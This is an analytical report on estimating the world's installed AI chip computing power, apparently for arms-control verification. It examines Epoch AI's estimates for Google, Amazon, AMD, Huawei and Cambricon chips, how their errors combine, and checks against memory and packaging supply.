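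Broadcom may not supply every future TPU. TrendForce's *Google Led TPU Innovation with Patent Spike* says that Broadcom and MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, have reportedly reserved more manufacturing capacity as Google's orders grow. An estimate based on Broadcom's revenue would miss any TPUs that Google buys through MediaTek. TrendForce also estimated that TPU shipments would grow by more than 40% in 2026, but this is a poor guide to growth in computing power because the mix of chips is changing so fast.

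### Amazon

Amazon's main AI chip in 2025 was the Trainium2. Amazon doesn't sell it, and no supplier's accounts would reveal the volume the way Broadcom's do for Google's TPUs. Amazon owns the chip designer Annapurna Labs and does much of the work itself, and its outside design partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that each Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, but there is no reliable figure for total spending from which to calculate the number of chips.

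Epoch AI therefore started with the data centres. Amazon has built a group of sites called Project Rainier for Anthropic, its largest customer for computing power. According to Data Centre Magazine's *AWS*, Amazon said in October 2025 that nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running there and that it expected Anthropic to be using more than a million by the end of the year. Epoch AI used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two Rainier sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1 million chips at the end of 2025.

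To get from these two sites to all Trainium2s, an analyst has to estimate what share of the total they hold:

**all Trainium2s = chips at the two sites ÷ (sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s)**

Epoch AI put the first share at 70–85%, based on a SemiAnalysis estimate of what Anthropic was using before the sites opened. It put the second at 60–90%, which it calls a rough guess. With 1.03 million chips at the sites, the lowest shares give a total of about 2.5 million, nearly double the roughly 1.35 million that the highest shares give.

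When Epoch AI first published its data in January 2026, it estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2s. On 5 February, Amazon announced that more than 1.4 million had "landed", so the first estimate was almost 80% too high. At 1.5 Trainium2s per H100e, the difference of 1.1 million chips equals about 730,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all the AI chips Huawei produced in 2025.

Epoch AI's January table gives 5th and 95th percentiles for TPUs, AMD's chips and Huawei's, but not for the Trainium2, so the disclosed figure cannot be checked against a published interval. A note instead says that Epoch AI was "relatively confident" that Amazon had shipped more than 2 million. The disclosed figure is 30% below that minimum. Epoch AI's statement elsewhere that it is least confident in its Trainium estimates was a better guide to the size of the error.

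Epoch AI's methodology now includes a simulation that uses the data centre evidence. Its median is 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure falls inside this interval, near the bottom. But the simulation appears on the same page as a discussion of the disclosure, so it can't count as a successful prediction.

The disclosure doesn't show which input was wrong. If the two sites held about 1 million chips, they had almost three quarters of all Trainium2s, and both shares were near the top of their ranges. If the shares were in the middle of their ranges, the sites held only about 800,000. Either way, counting chips at known sites gave a reasonable minimum for Amazon's total but did little to establish a maximum, because the rest of the estimate depended on how many chips were at sites nobody had examined.

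A supply-side forecast by Morgan Stanley came much closer. In February 2025, the bank used TSMC's packaging allocations to predict that Amazon's suppliers would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. Adding the roughly 300,000 that Epoch AI now assigns to 2024 gives 1.4 million. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the forecast was almost a year old and chips reach data centres some time after packaging.

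Even the disclosed number is uncertain, because "landed" is ambiguous and the number probably describes early February, not the end of December. Epoch AI suggests these two ambiguities might add an error of about 10%, or some 90,000 H100e.

Estimates for Amazon's other chips are even less certain. For the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips, a SemiAnalysis chart suggests about 200,000 were produced in 2024, while a total from Omdia implies about 1 million. Because these chips are only about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2, the gap between the two figures is about 160,000 H100e. The newer Trainium3 became generally available through Amazon's cloud service in December 2025. Epoch AI left it out of the model it described in February 2026 because Amazon had given no volumes, and acknowledged that its Amazon total might therefore be too low. Morgan Stanley had forecast about 180,000 Trainium3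 chips for 2025.

Epoch AI's revisions to its TPU and Trainium2 estimates almost cancel out. It added roughly 800,000 H100e of TPUs in January and removed about 730,000 H100e of Trainium2s in March. Someone who followed only the combined total for Google and Amazon might have concluded that the estimates were stable.

### AMD

AMD's AI chips, the Instinct series, are conventional products sold to outside buyers, so Epoch AI can use almost the same method as for Nvidia. But AMD's data centre revenue combines Instinct GPUs with EPYC central processors, which aren't AI chips. AMD has disclosed that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, and that quarterly Instinct revenue first passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. For most other quarters, Epoch AI has to estimate the split.

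AMD's data centre revenue was $3.24 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that Instinct, AMD's line of AI chips, accounted for 25–40% of it, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. Price estimates also vary, from $10,000 to $15,000 for the MI300X, AMD's main AI chip in 2024. But AMD is a small part of the world total. Epoch AI's estimates for AMD in 2024 and the first nine months of 2025 add up to about 1 million H100e, so a 20% error across the whole period would be about 200,000 H100e.

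### Huawei

For Huawei's Ascend chips, Epoch AI compares volume estimates from analysts, journalists and the US government and chooses among them, rather than using a revenue model. Almost all of these estimates are for two models, the 910B and the more powerful 910C. The H100e column below converts each source's 2025 volumes using Epoch AI's average speeds, about 0.34 H100e for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

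| Source | 910B | 910C | Total | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | no split | no split | 200,000 | 67,000–154,000 |
| Bloomberg | no figure | 300,000 | no figure | 230,000 (910C only) |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

The Commerce Department's total is a quarter of SemiAnalysis's, but the two may not cover the same chips. Epoch AI suggests that the department might have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Until the United States tightened its export controls, Huawei also used processor dies from TSMC and imported memory. China could therefore have made 200,000 Ascends from domestic parts and another 600,000 with foreign ones, in which case both totals would be right. This is a guess, and if the department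 meant all Ascends, at least one of the totals is badly wrong.

An agreement on AI chips would need to count all Ascends, since a finished Ascend can do the same work wherever its parts came from. A negotiator who mistook the department's figure for that total could start with an estimate several hundred thousand H100e too low.

Bernstein and SemiAnalysis both give volumes for the same two models, so differences in scope can't explain their disagreement as easily. Their totals are only 15% apart, but SemiAnalysis's figures imply over 40% more computing power because it expects a much larger share of 910Cs. Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis's estimate for the 910C because it is far more detailed, while the other estimates are public only through press reports. That preference is sensible, but it means Epoch AI's figure largely repeats SemiAnalysis's, so the similarity of the last two rows isn't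 independent confirmation.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei's 2025 chips is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. Bernstein's volumes, at about 390,000, fall outside it, as does any reading of the Commerce Department's figure. The interval therefore understates the disagreement among the people who study Huawei. Epoch AI calls its Ascend intervals "relatively unprincipled" and warns readers not to take them too literally.

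Estimates for 2024 varied similarly. The Chinese outlet 36Kr reported about 400,000 shipments of the 910B, SemiAnalysis and Bernstein estimated 450,000, and the Financial Times reported 200,000. For 2026, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its 910C production from about 300,000. That would bring it to 600,000 chips, the number Epoch AI believes Huawei had already made in 2025. The reported growth rate is therefore of little use until the sources agree on 2025 production.

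### Cambricon

Cambricon is the only one of these companies that publishes unit counts. Its annual report for 2025 lists 127,673 chips produced and 117,436 sold. These totals include edge chips, which are small, cheap chips for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI removes them to count the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI accelerator.

To do this, Epoch AI first estimates the price of an edge chip. The growth rates in the annual report imply that Cambricon sold about 38,900 chips of all kinds in 2024, and Epoch AI believes that about 25,000 were Siyuan 590s. Dividing that year's edge revenue of 6.54 million yuan by the remaining 13,900 chips gives about 471 yuan each. Edge revenue fell to 3.39 million yuan in 2025, or about 7,200 chips at the same price. Subtracting these from that year's total sales leaves 110,000 Siyuan 590s.

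The assumed price of edge chips hardly affects the estimated number of Siyuan 590s. If edge chips sold for half the assumed price in 2025, Cambricon would have sold twice as many of them, and the estimate for the Siyuan 590 would fall by less than 7%. No comparable check exists for the Ascend, and the highest published total for 2025 is four times the lowest.

Cambricon's computing power is less certain than its chip count. Epoch AI uses a reported 8-bit speed of 512 trillion operations per second, which makes 110,000 Siyuan 590s equivalent to about 29,000 H100e. Other reports give a 16-bit speed of 345 trillion. If the 8-bit speed is twice that, as Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's 910C, the same chips provide about 35% more computing power.

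The annual report also shows that Cambricon produced about 10,000 more chips than it sold in 2025. A count of sales would miss any that were still in its warehouses.

The only figure for 2026 is a target. Bloomberg reported that Cambricon aimed to produce 500,000 chips, of which up to 300,000 would be the Siyuan 590 and its more powerful successor, the 690. Epoch AI's summary table lists all 500,000 under those two models, which would overstate their number by at least 200,000 if Bloomberg's breakdown is correct. Cambricon's next annual report should provide an actual count, but analysts will still have to work out how many of each model it includes.

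## How the errors combine into a world total

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold since 2022 had a combined computing power of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Its methodology page gives no uncertainty interval for this figure. Chipmakers sold more than half of that computing power in 2025. Epoch AI's first published total, "more than 15 million" in January 2026, was lower mainly because it was loosely rounded and left out most of the fourth quarter. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart that probably draws on the same database, puts that quarter's shipments at 4.5 million H100e, including 2.96 million from Nvidia and 976,000 from Google. Adding these shipments to Epoch AI's estimates for earlier quarters, with the Amazon figure corrected, gives 20.5 million H100e.

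The newest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reported in November 2026 that the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. A Russian-language article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 12.2 million H100e by mid-2025, so the total for mid-2026 would be about 32 million. Epoch AI's description of its Nvidia model still stops in October 2025, so the newer total is harder to check.

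This growth is slower than the long-run rate of 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) that Epoch AI calculated earlier. Epoch AI got that rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales since 2022. At 3.3 times a year, sales double every seven months. At 2.6 times a year, the stock doubles in a little under nine months. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues attribute that doubling time to Epoch AI in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*. They put the stock in August 2026 at about 20 million chips, but that appears to be the total for the end of 2025.

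Growth may have slowed, but the earlier estimate may also have been too high. Epoch AI's data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024, so total sales appear to jump in the first quarter of that year. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because these companies made less than 10% of the total at the time. But in its January 2026 table, they account for 232,000 of the 925,000 H100e sold in the first quarter of 2024, or 25%. If they had the same share in 2022 and 2023, the fitted growth rate would be closer to 3 than to 3.3. The published interval doesn't account for the missing data, since it measures only how far the quarterly figures scatter around the fitted line.

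### Adding up the errors

Most of Epoch AI's intervals for a single chip in a single quarter span a factor of about two. The interval for a total can be much narrower in percentage terms, because an overestimate of one chip may offset an underestimate of another. How much they offset depends on whether the errors are correlated:

**σ²(total) = Σ σᵢ² + 2 Σ ρᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ**

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error in part i, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors in parts i and j. The second sum includes each pair of parts once. If the errors are independent, every ρ is zero and the second sum disappears. If they always move together, every ρ is 1 and the standard deviations add up.

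Suppose a total has 16 equal parts, each uncertain by 40%. If the errors are independent, the total is uncertain by 10%, because the percentage is divided by the square root of the number of parts. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the total is still uncertain by 40%.

The table below applies this to Epoch AI's estimates, in millions of H100e. The low and high columns are the sums of its 5th and 95th percentiles across every chip and quarter, which assumes that all the errors for one designer go in the same direction. Epoch AI gave no percentiles for Amazon, so that row uses the disclosed 1.4 million Trainium2s with a 10% margin, plus between 200,000 and 1 million older chips. The Nvidia and Google figures run to about the end of October 2025, AMD's to September and the others to December.

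| Designer | Central estimate | Low | High | Half the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.4 | 9.6 | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| Google | 3.1 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Amazon | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| AMD | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The central estimates add up to 17.3 million. For errors with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, half the width of a 90% interval is 1.645 standard deviations, so the formula also works with the numbers in the last column. If the five designers' errors are independent of each other, the total is uncertain by:

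**√(1.9² + 1.0² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 2.2 million H100e, or 13%**

Other assumptions about correlation give very different results from the same data. The last column applies each percentage to the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

| Assumption | Error in the total | Interval around 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip and quarter independent | ±0.6 million (3%) | 19.3–20.7 million |
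| Errors shared within each designer only | ±2.2 million (13%) | 17.5–22.5 million |
| Also a correlation of 0.3 between designers | ±2.7 million (15%) | 17–23 million |
| All errors move together | ±3.5 million (20%) | 16–24 million |

The first row is almost certainly wrong. If the errors in Epoch AI's quarterly Blackwell estimates were independent, the 90% interval for all Blackwells sold through October 2025 would extend about 160,000 chips on either side of the estimate. The total that Jensen Huang disclosed was 460,000 above the estimate. Either the quarterly errors had a common cause or each quarter's interval was far too narrow. The TPU revision of January 2026 supports the same conclusion, because it added about 800,000 H100e when independent errors would have allowed for only about 280,000.

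Errors in the counts can share a cause. Epoch AI uses one price range for all the Hoppers sold in a calendar year, so if its 2024 price is too high, its counts for all four quarters are too low. Similarly, an error in the estimate of Broadcom's profit margin affects the estimated price of every TPU. A simulation can account for this by drawing one price and applying it to the whole year, but a reader who combines the published quarterly intervals as if they were independent will leave out the shared error.

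The estimates for different chip designers also share assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that high-bandwidth memory costs $10–20 per gigabyte when it estimates how much more an H200 sells for than an H100. Memory prices also go into its estimates of the B300's price and the production cost of each TPU. If memory cost more than assumed, these estimates would be too low and the model would overcount both Nvidia's and Google's chips. Epoch AI also uses SemiAnalysis's work for Nvidia's prices, the timing of Amazon's production and Huawei's volumes, so a bias in that work could affect the counts for all three companies. Nobody has measured how strongly the errors for different designers are correlated, and the 0.3 in the table is only an illustration.

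Some errors partly offset each other. Nvidia's revenue is known, so any money wrongly assigned to Hopper must be missing from Blackwell. But the resulting errors in computing power don't fully cancel, because a dollar spent on B200s buys about twice as much computing power as one spent on 2024 Hoppers. Moving $1 billion from one to the other changes the total by 33,000 H100e.

Most of the error in the world total comes from Nvidia because it is so much larger than the other designers. Knowing the other four designers' sales exactly would reduce the error only from 13% to 11%. Eliminating the Huawei error alone would narrow the world total's range by less than 10,000 H100e either way, even though Huawei's own range runs from about 0.6 million to 0.9 million. An accurate world total therefore doesn't show that anyone has counted China's domestic chips accurately.

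### What the intervals omit

The simulations vary the inputs for chips that Epoch AI tracks, but they don't allow for chips outside the database or chips that no longer work. Omitting untracked chips makes the total too low, and counting broken ones makes it too high, so accounting for either would shift the whole interval as well as widen it.

**Untracked designers.** Epoch AI says the chip designers it leaves out account for at most 10% of the world's computing power, which would add 2.2 million H100e to the tracked 20 million. The available evidence suggests a smaller number. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel once expected to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, but it probably sold far fewer, since it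 wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in the middle of that year. Even the original target would have added little more than 1% to the world total.

Start-ups are harder to assess. Groq told investors that it expected $500 million in revenue in 2025, and Epoch AI found little public information on shipments by Cerebras or SambaNova. The 10% limit may also become outdated as Broadcom delivers more custom chips to Meta and OpenAI.

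**Gaming and other non-data-centre chips.** Data centre products have brought in close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years. In fiscal 2025 they earned $115.3 billion, which would leave about $13 billion for gaming, professional graphics and cars. At the computing power per dollar of 2024 Hoppers, that would have bought about 450,000 H100e. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because these products vary widely in price and speed. Epoch AI considers them less suitable for major AI work, so few of them would belong in a count of capacity for large training runs.

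The database leaves out chips sold before tracking began. Its first year is 2022, when Nvidia sold about 270,000 H100e. If Nvidia sold as much in 2021, including that year would add 1.3% to the stock at the end of 2025. Data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start only in 2024. If the three together had a quarter of the market in 2023, as they did in early 2024 according to the January table, they sold about 430,000 H100e that year. Together, the two omissions come to less than 4% of the stock, and some of these chips will have stopped working by now.

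Retirement due to age makes little difference to the total. Even if every chip lasted only three years, the short end of Epoch AI's range for Nvidia, only those sold in 2022 would have been retired by the end of 2025. Nvidia's and Google's 2022 sales add up to about 280,000 H100e in the database, or 1.4% of the later stock.

**Failures.** Chips can also fail when they are nearly new, so recent growth in the stock reduces this error less. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that failures had removed about 7% of installed Nvidia computing power, or up to 27% on pessimistic assumptions. For a stock of 20 million H100e, that would be a loss of 1.4 million or 5.4 million. The larger loss exceeds any error in the table above.

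The share of chips lost depends on how fast the stock is growing. If sales grow exponentially and a constant fraction of working chips fails each year:

**share of all chips sold that have failed = f ÷ (f + g)**

In this formula, f is the annual failure rate and g is the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor. If 10% of chips fail each year and sales grow 3.3-fold annually, g is 1.19 and 7.7% of all chips ever sold have failed. The share is 9.5% at 2.6-fold growth and almost 20% at 1.5-fold growth. If growth slowed sharply, a count that ignored failures would become much too high within a few years.

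Epoch AI calls the effect of depreciation "negligible" in its analysis of growth, and a steady percentage loss does have little effect on a growth rate. Depreciation matters more for the size of the stock, where a 7% loss is about half the 13% error from all the modelled inputs. The loss might roughly offset the chips from untracked designers, but neither quantity is known well enough to rely on that.

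The total also overstates how much computing power is switched on. If chips took three months on average to reach operation after delivery, none of the 4.5 million H100e sold in the last quarter of 2025 would have been running at the end of the year, leaving about 16 million H100e in operation. The chips not yet running would still belong in an arms-control count.

### The unit as a source of error

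Even a perfect count of chips would leave uncertainty about what they could do. The H100e measures only peak speed, which leaves out how much memory a chip has, how fast it can read from that memory, how quickly chips can exchange results and how well the software uses the hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that memory and software are critical to a chip's performance, but uses the H100e because nothing better is available.

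Chips with similar memory can have very different peak speeds. The table compares three chips with an H100.

| Chip | Relative 8-bit speed | Relative memory capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | about 1 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

The Siyuan 590 chips that Cambricon sold in 2025 count as only about 29,000 H100e, but they have as much memory as 110,000 H100s. Which number better describes the stock depends on the job, since one limited by arithmetic would run slowly on these chips, while one limited by memory capacity might be slowed less.

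Epoch AI has shown how much the choice of measure affects the world total. Its Inference Performance Index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI models carry out agentic tasks, which involve many steps done largely without human help. In the modelled workload, each request has 262,000 tokens (small pieces of text) already stored in memory, and the chip processes about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on the chip's peak speed, but also on the size and speed of its memory, its links to other chips and its support for low-precision arithmetic.

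By this measure, the same stock of chips grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold in 8-bit operations. The 90% interval for the 4.6-fold figure is 4.2 to 5.1, which reflects uncertainty about shipments and the mix of hardware. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's peak computing power but 73% of its capacity for agentic work. Google's TPU v7 had about 14% of that capacity, and all other chips, including Hopper, Trainium and Ascend, made up the remaining 13%.

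These percentages imply that 1 H100e of Blackwell chips provided about 2.7 times as much agentic capacity as 1 H100e of all other chips. The difference between individual chips can be larger. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300, the version of the B300 used in Nvidia's large rack systems, can do eight times as much agentic work as an H200. Its 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times as high. If one country had a million H100e of H200s and another had a million H100e of GB300s, the second could therefore run about three times as many AI agents.

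When Epoch AI compared the index with measurements on an AI model called Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. If the index overrated every chip by the same factor, the growth rate and the shares would not change. But if it overrated only the B300 and GB300 by a factor of two, correcting the error would lower their share of the world's agentic capacity from 47% to 31%. The index also covers only running AI models, so it can't simply replace the H100e in an agreement that limits training.

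The gap between the two growth rates may narrow. In Epoch AI's model, moving from an H200 to a GB300 multiplies agentic capacity by eight, but moving from a GB300 to the VR200 version of Rubin multiplies it by only about 2.2. A limit expressed in H100e would still become less meaningful with each generation that improves memory and networking more than peak speed.

### What the revisions imply about the intervals

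If 90% intervals are reliable, about one in ten true values should fall outside them. Company disclosures have allowed only two reasonably clean tests of Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia's Blackwell total was above Epoch AI's range, and Amazon's Trainium2 total was below Epoch AI's stated minimum. If both ranges had been reliable 90% intervals with independent errors, the chance of both missing would have been 1%. Two cases are too few to measure reliability, and Epoch AI attached no probability to the Trainium2 minimum, but the results suggest that its stated ranges are too narrow.

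The changelog also records errors that a Monte Carlo simulation cannot detect, because every run repeats them. One was the bug that made Epoch AI's Nvidia model use the wrong prices. Another was in a related database of chip owners, where Epoch AI had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other". This inflated the database's world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%, until Epoch AI corrected it in April 2026. Comparing the model with other data can expose such errors, and Epoch AI makes this easier by publishing its code and corrections.

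The TPU and Trainium2 revisions almost cancelled out in the world total, but they were far larger as percentages of Google's and Amazon's individual totals. If both had gone in the same direction, they would have changed the world total by about 1.5 million H100e, or 9% of the January table's corrected total. That is still less than the 13% error calculated above.

Each disclosure improved the estimates for the chips it covered, but almost half of the 32 million H100e sold by mid-2026 reached customers after October 2025, the date of Huang's figures. Given these later sales and the two failed tests, an error of about 20% is a safer assumption for the world total than 13%. That would put the stock at 16 to 24 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 26 to 38 million in mid-2026, before any adjustment for untracked designers or failed chips.

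## Checking the total against memory and packaging supply

Analysts can also count AI chips from the parts and packaging they require. A leading accelerator needs a processor die from an advanced production line, several stacks of HBM, and a packaging step that joins them. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the H100 as an 814-square-millimetre die surrounded by five working stacks of memory. These sit on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. TSMC assembles the package using a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate).

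Very few firms supply these parts. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into processor dies, and it controls almost all CoWoS packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. A company can keep its chip sales secret, but it still needs these parts, so their total supply limits how many accelerators all companies combined could have made.

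Epoch AI has built a model that compares this supply with the parts needed for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips in 2024 and 2025. The *AI chip components documentation* lists checking Epoch AI's own sales estimates as one of the model's purposes.

### From chips to wafers and memory

The model starts with the estimated number of each chip sold per quarter and works out what went into them:

**logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)**

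**CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)**

**HBM in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield**

A yield is the proportion of dies or packages that work. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package ruins the dies and memory inside it.

Factories use the parts some time before the finished chip is sold. Epoch AI assumes a gap of about ten weeks for logic wafers and eight weeks for packaging and memory. It therefore assigns two-thirds of the packaging and memory for each quarter's sales to the previous quarter.

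Chips held in inventory have used up parts but don't appear in sales figures. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, recorded at production cost. Epoch AI estimates how much of this was for GPUs and divides that amount by the production cost per chip to get the number of chips. It used the same method on the $1.9 billion that Nvidia wrote off on H20s after the United States restricted their export in April 2025. The result, 600,000 to 700,000 chips, matches separate reports of how many H20s Nvidia had left, which is some evidence that the method works.

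Reuters also reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. They would add 3.5% to the 20 million H100e sold by then.

The supply figures are also estimates. TSMC reports its wafer revenue for each generation of production technology, and Epoch AI divides this by an assumed price per wafer to estimate the number of wafers. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI uses analysts' figures of 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and assumes steady growth in between.

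For HBM, Epoch AI divides a supplier's revenue by its market share:

**world HBM market = one supplier's HBM revenue ÷ that supplier's market share**

Micron said its HBM revenue reached nearly $2 billion in the quarter to August 2025. Epoch AI puts the whole market at $9.5 billion for the third quarter, which gives Micron a share of about 21%. If the true share was 19%, the market was about $10.5 billion. Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly ones because they agree with Micron's estimates of the whole market, about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. Under an agreement, manufacturers' records could replace most of these estimates.

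### Converting packaging wafers into B200s

The published parameters are enough to estimate how many B200s TSMC can package on one CoWoS wafer. According to Epoch AI, the B200 has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. TechInsights (2025), a firm that analyses the insides of chips, found eight memory stacks beside them, and Epoch AI allows 11 by 11 millimetres for each stack. The dies and stacks together cover about 2,570 square millimetres.

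With narrow gaps between the parts, the package might need a rectangle of 52 by 56 millimetres. A wafer is 300 millimetres across. If the outer 3 millimetres are unusable, 16 of these rectangles fit in a regular grid. The table applies this count to 10,000 wafers, with an illustrative packaging yield of 90%.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers | 10,000 |
| Multiply by 16 packages per wafer | 160,000 packages |
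| Multiply by 90% packaging yield | 144,000 working B200s |
| Multiply by 2.53 H100e per B200 | 364,000 H100e |

Yield is the least certain of these inputs. Epoch AI's range for the B200 is 65% to 95%, which would give between 104,000 and 152,000 working chips.

Epoch AI's cost estimates imply a similar number of packages per wafer. *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts packaging at about $1,100 per chip, and the component model uses $17,000 per wafer for this type of CoWoS. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 15.5 working packages per wafer, compared with 14.4 in the table. Epoch AI calculated the $1,100 by spreading TSMC's packaging revenue over an assumed 4.5 to 5 million Blackwells, so this ratio can't help establish how many Blackwells there are.

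The memory conversion is simpler. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM at about $15 per gigabyte, or about $2,880 in total. At a 90% packaging yield, Nvidia has to buy about $3,200 of memory for each working chip.

### How much of the supply the four designers used

In a short analysis, Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. Its fuller methodology gives the slightly lower shares shown below. The CoWoS total follows from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia used 377,000 wafers, or 58.5% of the supply.

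| Component | Supply in 2025 | Used by the four designers | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | about 640,000 wafers | 87% | about 83,000 wafers |
| HBM | $35 billion | 90% | $3.5 billion |
| Advanced logic | about 3.8 million wafers | 10% | about 3.4 million wafers |

Logic wafer supply is a poor check on the total because most logic wafers go into phones, computers and networking equipment. Epoch AI believes that Apple alone uses more of the newest type of TSMC wafer covered by the model than all four AI chip designers combined. The four could have made several times as many chips as estimated without running out of logic wafers. The supplies of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) set much tighter limits because AI chips use most of both.

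The two sets of shares differ partly because Epoch AI treated time lags and unfinished chips differently. In the short analysis, it assumed that half of Nvidia's unfinished chips had reached packaging. In the fuller one, it assumed 70% and measured supply over a different period. The share of CoWoS supply left over was below 10% in one version and 13% in the other. A difference of 3% of supply is about 19,000 wafers, enough to make B200s with the computing power of 700,000 H100s.

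In about 0% of the runs in Epoch AI's Monte Carlo simulation for 2025 as a whole, the four designers' chips needed more CoWoS packaging than existed. In about 5%, they needed more HBM than existed. Using more than the supply is close to impossible, unless a designer had bought memory the year before. The low percentages therefore show that the sales estimates are compatible with the estimated supply, but they don't give the probability that the sales estimates are correct.

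The 5% also indicates how uncertain the estimate of leftover memory is. If the central estimate is 10% of supply and there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below zero, a bell-shaped distribution would have a 90% interval from about 0% to 20% of supply, or from nothing to $7 billion.

Results for single quarters are less reliable because they depend on the assumed time lags. The four designers' estimated share of CoWoS was 99% in the first quarter of 2025 and 83% in the second. In many of the runs, the first-quarter estimate exceeded the supply, possibly because Epoch AI assigned some of the packaging to the wrong quarter.

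### The memory gap of late 2024

The leftover with the clearest cause came at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that about 38% of fourth-quarter HBM supply went to buyers other than the four designers, while Epoch AI's methodology page gives 36%, or $2.65 billion. The United States restricted HBM exports to China that December, and Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled memory before the rules took effect.

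SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in December alone. If these were mostly older 16-gigabyte stacks at $12 to $15 per gigabyte, they were worth $1.3–1.7 billion, or between half and two-thirds of the leftover.

The size of the leftover is weaker evidence than it appears. According to Epoch AI, the four designers used 64–68% of HBM throughout 2024, so about a third of the supply went elsewhere in every quarter. The leftover rose by about $1 billion between the third and fourth quarters, but the whole market also grew by half. It then fell to about $940 million, or 15% of supply, in the first quarter of 2025. This fall is more informative because it would be expected if Chinese buyers had lost access.

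An analyst who saw only the leftover could not have known that the memory was in China. The separate estimate of Samsung's exports showed that. The model can give analysts a reason to look further, but they need other evidence to identify the buyer.

The stockpile could also supply later chip production, but a count of chip sales in 2024 would not have included it. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four of these stacks, so 7 million would be enough for 1.75 million chips, or about 600,000 H100e, if every stack ended up in a working chip and Huawei had enough processor dies. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all the Ascends that Huawei made in 2025.

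### What a residual of 5% or 10% could hold

The table converts the residual, the supply left after subtracting the four designers' estimated use, into computing power. It uses the 2025 supply and the conversions above, and assumes that all of the residual went into working Nvidia Blackwells. The memory figures are ranges because a B300 needs 50% more HBM than a B200 but has about the same 8-bit speed.

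| Residual | HBM | H100e that the HBM could supply | CoWoS wafers | H100e that the wafers could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.75 billion | 0.9–1.4 million | 32,000 | 1.2 million |
| 10% | $3.5 billion | 1.8–2.8 million | 64,000 | 2.3 million |

Each of these chips needs both memory and packaging, so the two figures can't be added together. A 10% residual in one year's supply is therefore about 2 million H100e. The earlier calculation from the sales models gave an error of 2.2 million for the total stock, so the component check is not precise enough to reduce that error much.

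For a given residual, these figures are an upper bound on the number of missing chips. The number would be that high only if someone had turned all the leftover memory and packaging into some of the most powerful chips available. Several known uses and errors could explain the residual instead.

**Other chip designers.** The model leaves out Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Huawei, Cambricon and several start-ups. The upper limit given earlier for designers missing from the sales database was 2.2 million H100e. That amount alone would explain a residual of 10%, although the limit may be too high.

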